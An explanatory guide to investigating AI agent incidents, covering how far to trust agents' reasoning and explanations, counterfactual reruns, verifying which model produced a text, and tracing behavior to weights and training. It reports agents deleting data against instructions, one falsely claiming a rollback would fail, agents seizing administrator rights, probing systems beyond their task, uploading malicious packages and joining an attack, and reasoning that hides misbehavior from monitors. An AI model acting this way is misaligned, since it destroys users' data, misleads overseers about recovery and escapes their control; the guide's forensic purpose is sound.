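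Reasoning in which an agent admits a violation is strong evidence, because the model has little to gain by inventing one. A harmless explanation deserves less trust, because a model trained to justify itself would also write one.

Even an unreliable explanation can suggest what to test. If the reasoning on night 41 mentions a sample invoice that looked like a copy, the investigator can add that invoice to the list of suspected causes and remove it in a counterfactual rerun. *why do models task game* applies this approach to models' motives for earning credit without doing the task as intended. It found that changing what DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success changed how often the model did this. These changes in behavior are better evidence of the model's motives than anything it might write about itself.

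*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. An investigator is usually better off than a monitor, because the damage has already occurred and left its own records.

### When the provider hides or summarizes the reasoning

Customers of hosted models often don't receive the full reasoning. Google, for example, offers summaries of its models' thoughts. A developer who was debugging an agent posted some in *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*. The summary for a question about the capital of France included "Seriously? That's basic geography." An investigator could easily mistake this for the original reasoning because it reads like a person thinking aloud.

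A summary of the model's reasoning is also generated text, and it may omit a crucial word. If the model wrote 3,000 words of reasoning on night 41 and the provider returned a 100-word summary, the lack of any mention of the supplier's email is very weak evidence that the model didn't consider it. The harness should label the summary as a summary and save any reasoning token count returned with it, so that investigators can estimate how much is missing. If the provider also returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the provider can read, the harness should save that too.

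Vendors can also change how much reasoning they show customers without much warning. In a forum thread called *Massive Regression*, developers complain that Google's AI Studio stopped showing detailed reasoning, and one user describes tricking the model into revealing it. Investigators shouldn't use that method to recover the reasoning from an old run, because the model would be writing new text and nobody could tell how closely it matched the original.

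Another option is to have a model infer the missing reasoning from the recorded input and the script. The result may be plausible but wrong, because different reasoning can lead from the same input to the same script. For example, the agent could have taken the filter from the email or from the sample invoices, and the input and script alone don't show which. A company can test this method by running the agent on an open-weight model, saving its full reasoning, and comparing that with the reasoning inferred from only the input and the script.

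The audit trail should keep inferred reasoning separate from recorded reasoning. In their survey of logging methods, Wang and colleagues count a method as recording reasoning only if the agent wrote the reasoning out. Saved inputs, replies and actions don't qualify.

Hidden reasoning doesn't prevent counterfactual reruns, which need only the input and the finished scripts.

### An explanation that proved wrong

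In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database despite instructions to make no changes. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data.

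The agent also wrote that it had panicked. Lemkin could check its statement about the rollback by trying a rollback, but nobody could check the claim of panic that way. A person might say the same thing after deleting a database, so a model trained on human writing could produce that claim whatever had caused the deletion.

False statements about recovery are particularly dangerous because people act on them immediately. If the invoice agent tells the company that no backup exists, somebody may start re-entering 4,312 invoices by hand and overwrite data that an administrator could have restored. If it reports a backup that doesn't exist, the company may delete the remaining copies. The company should check its storage before relying on either answer.

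Models can still be useful for judging transcripts, including their own. In a test reported in Intelligibberish's *Gemini Leads AI Models in Violating Safety Constraints* (2026), models broke safety rules under pressure to meet targets and then evaluated what they had done. Three advanced models correctly identified their actions as unethical 72.7% to 93.5% of the time. This doesn't establish the article's conclusion that the models knew their actions were unethical when they acted, because a model that recognizes a violation when asked to look for one may not have considered the question while it was working.

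### Weighing a comment from night 41

A sensible working rule is to check each claim in anything the agent wrote separately, against a record that the agent didn't write.

| Text | What it is good for | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the action | Stated intentions and possible causes | A plain statement of intent is strong evidence, but an omission is weak evidence |
| Code comment | Understanding what the code is meant to do | The code decides what it does, and a stated reason needs testing |
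| Explanation afterward | Ideas about where to look | It has no weight of its own until something else confirms it |

Suppose the script from night 41 contains the comment `# Supplier confirmed that pending invoices are duplicates` just above the deletion. The comment makes or implies four claims.

1. The code deletes pending invoices. The script and the database log both confirm this.
2. A supplier wrote that pending invoices are duplicates. The recorded input contains the email, so this is true.
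3. The supplier "confirmed" it. This is misleading, because nobody had asked the supplier.
4. The supplier's statement is the reason for the filter. The comment makes this more likely but can't establish it. The reruns provide the real evidence, since removing the sentence cut the rate of harmful scripts from 29% to 1%.

The investigator can also use the reruns to check how reliable such comments are. Suppose that, of the 58 regenerated scripts with the harmful filter, 40 have a comment that attributes the filter to the supplier and 18 don't. Anyone who relied on the comments would blame the email for only those 40, but by the earlier estimate of 97%, about 56 of the 58 needed the supplier's sentence. The email therefore probably caused the filter in at least 16 of the 18 scripts whose comments don't mention it.

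## Tracing the cause to a model and its weights

The reruns showed that the supplier's sentence and the company's vague instruction both contributed to the filter on night 41. They showed this for only one model, and another might have ignored the email. The investigator has to establish which model wrote the script before blaming that model or asking whether its weights, the numbers it learned in training, explain the filter.

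### When the logged name misleads

The harness's record contains the model name that it requested and the name that the provider returned. Matching names usually identify the model, but there are exceptions:

- Some names are aliases. A name ending in "latest" refers to whichever version the provider currently offers, so a log can contain the same name before and after a change of model.
- A provider may update a model, or the hidden instructions that go with it, without changing the name.
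- A gateway or provider may send a request to a fallback model if the first choice is overloaded. The returned name should reveal this, but the harness has to save it for each of the night's 30 calls.
- A host may run a compressed version. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 30 billion weights from 60 GB to 15 GB. The model is then cheaper to run, but its scores change slightly.

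Faulty software can also change a model's output even when the model is correctly identified. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug on Anthropic's servers that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and made obvious syntax errors in code. In another case, several companies hosted the open-weight model Kimi K2, and at some of them its tool calls scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to those of a reference version.

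If such a bug had been active on night 41, an investigator could easily have blamed the weights for a fault in the servers. Regenerating the script after the repair would have given a misleadingly low rate.

### How Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to check whether a particular model, with particular settings, produced a text. The checker uses the seed to fix the random part of sampling, so only the model's scores can make the output differ.

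The method suits software that samples with the "Gumbel-max trick", which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, list as the method used by vLLM. Instead of dividing up the range from 0 to 1, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + *T* × random number

*T* is the temperature. If the random numbers follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, each token has exactly the same chance as under the softmax formula. The check then has five steps:

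1. The provider generates a text with a seed that the checker also has.
2. The checker feeds the recorded input and output through a trusted copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores at every position, because the copy doesn't have to write anything.
3. The checker recreates the random numbers from the seed and adds them to the scores. The token with the highest total is the one the trusted copy would have chosen.
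4. The checker subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. The result, called the divergence, is zero if the tokens match. An upper limit keeps a few extreme values from dominating.
5. The checker averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the averages from correctly configured machines.

Take the three candidate column names again, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1.

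| | `number` | `amount` | `status` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the trusted copy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Random number from the seed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Total | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The trusted copy picks `status`. If the recorded script also has `status`, the divergence is zero. If the provider instead ran a compressed version that scored the tokens 2.5, 0.9 and −0.2, its totals would be 2.6, 1.3 and 2.3. It would pick `number`, and the divergence would be 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4.

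A single mismatch proves little, because rounding can also change which token is chosen when the top candidates are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that this numerical noise mostly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. A mismatch doesn't affect later predictions the way it does in regeneration, because the trusted copy predicts each token from the recorded text before it. With the correct setup, over 98% of tokens match exactly.

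### How well it detects a changed setup

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random sample from a faulty setup diverges more than a random sample from a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
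| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.000 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.702 |

The main result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. This slightly overstates how well the method would serve an investigator, who needs to keep false accusations rare. When the researchers counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, the score was 0.977 at 300 tokens, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.

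A forty-line script has perhaps 400 tokens, which is only just enough to reveal heavy compression. A script probably provides less evidence per token than the chat conversations used in the tests, because code is often more predictable and a compressed model will usually choose the same token as the original when the choice is obvious. The investigator should therefore check the script together with the run's other replies.

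The first row contains a warning. If the harness logs the wrong seed, an honest provider will look guilty within 100 tokens.

All these faults are changes to one model's setup. A different model should diverge much further and be easier to detect, though the researchers didn't test this. The method also checks only one candidate model at a time, so if the text doesn't fit the model in the log, the investigator has to repeat the check with every other model that might have written it.

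### What customers of hosted models lack

Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling method, and the invoice company has none of them. Its provider has the weights and the sampling code, and could check night 41 if it kept the seed. Rinberg and colleagues propose that providers run such checks routinely on a separate server, mainly to catch intruders who smuggle out stolen weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. The same checks would also reveal software faults.

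Customers of open-weight models can also check text without a seed by measuring how improbable it is, on average, under a trusted copy of the model. Detecting faults such as compression this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, and a dishonest host can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature.

At temperature zero there are no random draws, so the seed doesn't matter. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's results were consistent with the nearly uncompressed model it advertised, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised 8-bit version. The other three diverged more. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older input format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

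A host can add text to the input after it leaves the customer's harness, so an audit trail that records the complete request may still omit some of what the model read. A spot check at temperature zero also can't rule out that a host runs a worse model at other temperatures.

Providers could supply better evidence if they saved short summaries of the model's internal activity while generating the text. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares these summaries and detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. But the summaries show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

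In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system of signed receipts. Each request fixes the software, chip type and seed. The receipt contains the model's identifier and hashes of the request and output. If somebody disputes the result, independent machines rerun the request with deterministic software and compare the outputs byte for byte.

That is a stronger test than Token-DiFR because it allows no differences. But until somebody reruns the request, the receipt is just the operator's signed claim. The system also accepts formal challenges only for a fixed period, which would be too short for damage that accountants discover at the end of the quarter.

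### Recognizing a model by its coding style

When there is no log to check, an investigator might find a script in a shared folder without knowing which agent left it there. Code stylometry is the attempt to identify a program's author from coding habits, such as how the author names variables and arranges functions.

The best classifier in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) identified the right model 97.56% of the time. XGBoost, a simpler classifier, was right 92.2% of the time. Four of the classifiers scored 1.6 to 3.1 points lower on code without comments, so comments contain some of the evidence but not most of it.

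These scores depend on a fixed list of candidates, so a classifier that was never trained on the true author's code will attribute it to the wrong candidate. Accuracy can also be misleading when one candidate is rare. Suppose that a fallback model writes 2% of the company's scripts, and a classifier distinguishes it from the usual model with 97.56% accuracy for scripts from either model. In 10,000 scripts, the classifier correctly identifies 195 of the fallback model's 200, but it also wrongly attributes 239 of the usual model's 9,800 to the fallback model. Only 45% of the scripts that it attributes to the fallback model really came from it.

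*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) points out that an investigator can get as many code samples as they want from a model, an advantage over identifying human programmers, who leave only a limited number. The company could have each candidate model write 200 invoice scripts and train a classifier on them. That classifier should work better than one trained on other tasks in another language. The same paper warns that identification may become much harder if models' coding styles converge.

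Style is therefore useful for narrowing the list of candidate models, but it is too weak as evidence to overrule a sound log. It also probably can't distinguish a model from a compressed copy.

### Running the same input through another version

Once the investigator knows which model wrote the script, the simplest test of its weights is to give the same recorded input to a different version. Suppose the provider released the current version a week before night 41, and a manager suspects that the update caused the incident. The previous version is still available, so the investigator runs the recorded request through it 200 times. The previous version writes the harmful filter in 50 scripts (25%), compared with 58 (29%) for the current version.

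For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

This gives a rise of 4 points, with an interval from −5 to 13. The interval includes both no change and a rise of 10 points, so the test doesn't show whether the update changed the risk.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the investigator would need

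*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

or about 1,900 runs per version. At up to 120,000 input tokens each, that is as many as 456 million tokens in total. The company shouldn't bother, because a version that writes the filter a quarter of the time is no solution. Night 17 also points away from the update, since the previous version was running then and wrote the same filter.

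Larger differences are easier to find. Anthropic ran nine models from the same points in the transcripts of three incidents. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise that a faulty setup had connected to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The table shows the approximate share of reruns in which each model did not go ahead with the attack on its next turn.

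| Transcript | Model that produced it | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

The weights clearly matter here, but no single transcript is enough to rank the models. Opus 5 looks perfect on the first transcript and as bad as the original model on the second.

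The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the original models. Anthropic examined these transcripts because those models had misbehaved in them, so they include the situations in which those models did worst. Night 41 introduces the same bias against the current version, because the investigator picked it out after that version failed. Running both versions on inputs from randomly selected nights would be fairer.

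Another problem is that the replacement model starts from the original's earlier actions, and Opus 5 might never have reached that point on its own. Anthropic therefore also ran the models from the beginning in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The auditing software tried to provoke bad behavior, so these figures are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting their behavior in ordinary work.

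### Comparing checkpoints from training

A difference in behavior between versions shows that the weights affect the behavior, but not when it arose. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. By running the same test on each checkpoint, they can see when a behavior appears or fades.

Anthropic measured what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, across training checkpoints. Another model scored 60 test runs per checkpoint from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.9 midway through and 1.7 near the end. Mythos 5.1 stayed below 2 throughout.

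Anthropic concludes that its reinforcement learning doesn't appear to encourage the behavior. That conclusion is reasonable for these two models, but they have the least biased reasoning. For Mythos 5, the model that caused the most concern, the evidence comes from the training tasks. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of these tasks early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely these mild forms relate to the severe form.

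OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. It used AI to review the reasoning recorded during training and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

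Training can reinforce such behavior. In one example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools had no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training software rewarded it for completing the task.

The rising rates make this explanation plausible. They are weaker evidence than running the same test on each checkpoint would be, because harder or broken tasks late in training could also have led agents to probe more. OpenAI was also looking for behavior it already knew about from the attack.

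### Tracing behavior to training data

Training-data attribution is an attempt to find the examples from which a model learned a behavior. The direct method, called ablation, is to retrain the model without some of the data, but repeating that for every example would take far too much compute for a large model.

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If *f* is the log probability of the recorded script, *L* the loss on one training example and *n* the number of examples, removing that example changes *f* by approximately

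(1/*n*) ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as each weight changes. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the average loss over all *n* examples, and is so large that researchers have to approximate it. An example gets a high score if learning from it changed the weights in a way that made the script more likely.

The formula assumes that training settled at a stable minimum and that removing one example makes only a small difference. It fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model generates its own examples during training, so an early change would alter all the later ones. As with input attribution, a high score applies only to the exact text of the script.

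The companies' investigations in 2026 examined types of training tasks instead of single examples. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for cases in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because it thought its surroundings were simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of training episodes, mostly in a group of computer-use tasks whose intended solution was sometimes unavailable. It still could not identify a single root cause for the incident.

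Changing the training produced clearer results. Anthropic tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This model carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%), while eight ordinary Claude models never did. In a separate experiment, adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning.

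This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to carry out such an attack. It doesn't prove that the same thing happened in OpenAI's model, which was trained differently. To test that, OpenAI would have to repeat that training without the suspect tasks.

### Why "prompt or weights" is often a false choice

After an incident, the customer tends to blame the model and the provider tends to blame the prompt. Both can be right, because how often a model writes bad filters depends on the input it is given.

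On night 41's input, removing the supplier's sentence cut the share of scripts containing the filter from 29% to 1%. Suppose another company's model, given the unchanged input, also writes the filter in only 1% of its scripts. By the same formula for the probability of necessity, the probability that the sentence was necessary is at least 97%, and so is the probability that choosing this model over the other one was necessary. The filter depended on both an email that contained a false rule and a model that would take a rule from a stranger's email.

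The same holds for more serious incidents. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the harness and system prompt from its commercial coding product could cut the rate of break-ins more than 100-fold compared with the simple prompts it uses for research. The experiments changed the harness and the prompt together, so they don't show which mattered more.

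Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points in the transcript where the model had found a real company's website, changing only the text it read. With the original text, the model went on to read from or attack the site in about 69% of reruns. A notice on the site saying that access wasn't permitted cut this to about 23%, and a firmer note in the user's message cut it to zero. Switching to Mythos 5.1 while keeping the original text also made an attack much less likely.

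It helps to ask who can make each repair. The company controls the agent's instruction and what the agent reads, so it can change either today. Only the provider can train the model to treat an outsider's claim as unverified, which takes longer but would also protect the provider's other customers.

### Who can still run the model

All of these tests require running the model, which may not be possible for long because providers retire old versions of hosted models. If the provider had withdrawn the previous version before the investigator tried it, nobody could have tested the manager's suspicion about the update. With an open-weight model, the company can keep its own copy, along with the serving software and the input format.

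Safety measures can also block access to a model. Outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face couldn't query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. According to the METR report by Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%.

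OpenAI reports that it had shut down the model family's known workloads and locked down the weights by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

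Locking the model away was a sensible response to an attack nobody yet understood, and it preserved the evidence. But it also kept the outsiders from editing a transcript to see whether the model would still have joined in. That experiment can be made fairly safe by having the model write only its next reply, on an isolated machine with no tools connected, while a person reads what it would have done. OpenAI could allow this under supervision without returning the model to its own researchers.

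Some developers have promised to keep old weights. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes later investigations possible, but the commitment doesn't entitle customers or outside investigators to run a retired model.

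The promise may also not cover some of the models that matter. One of Anthropic's four break-ins, in January 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than the released version. To be useful for forensics, the promise would need to cover any checkpoint involved in an incident and the software that ran it.

The invoice company can't rely on any of this. It should ask its provider when each model its agents use will be retired, and collect its regenerations from night 41 while the model used that night is still available.
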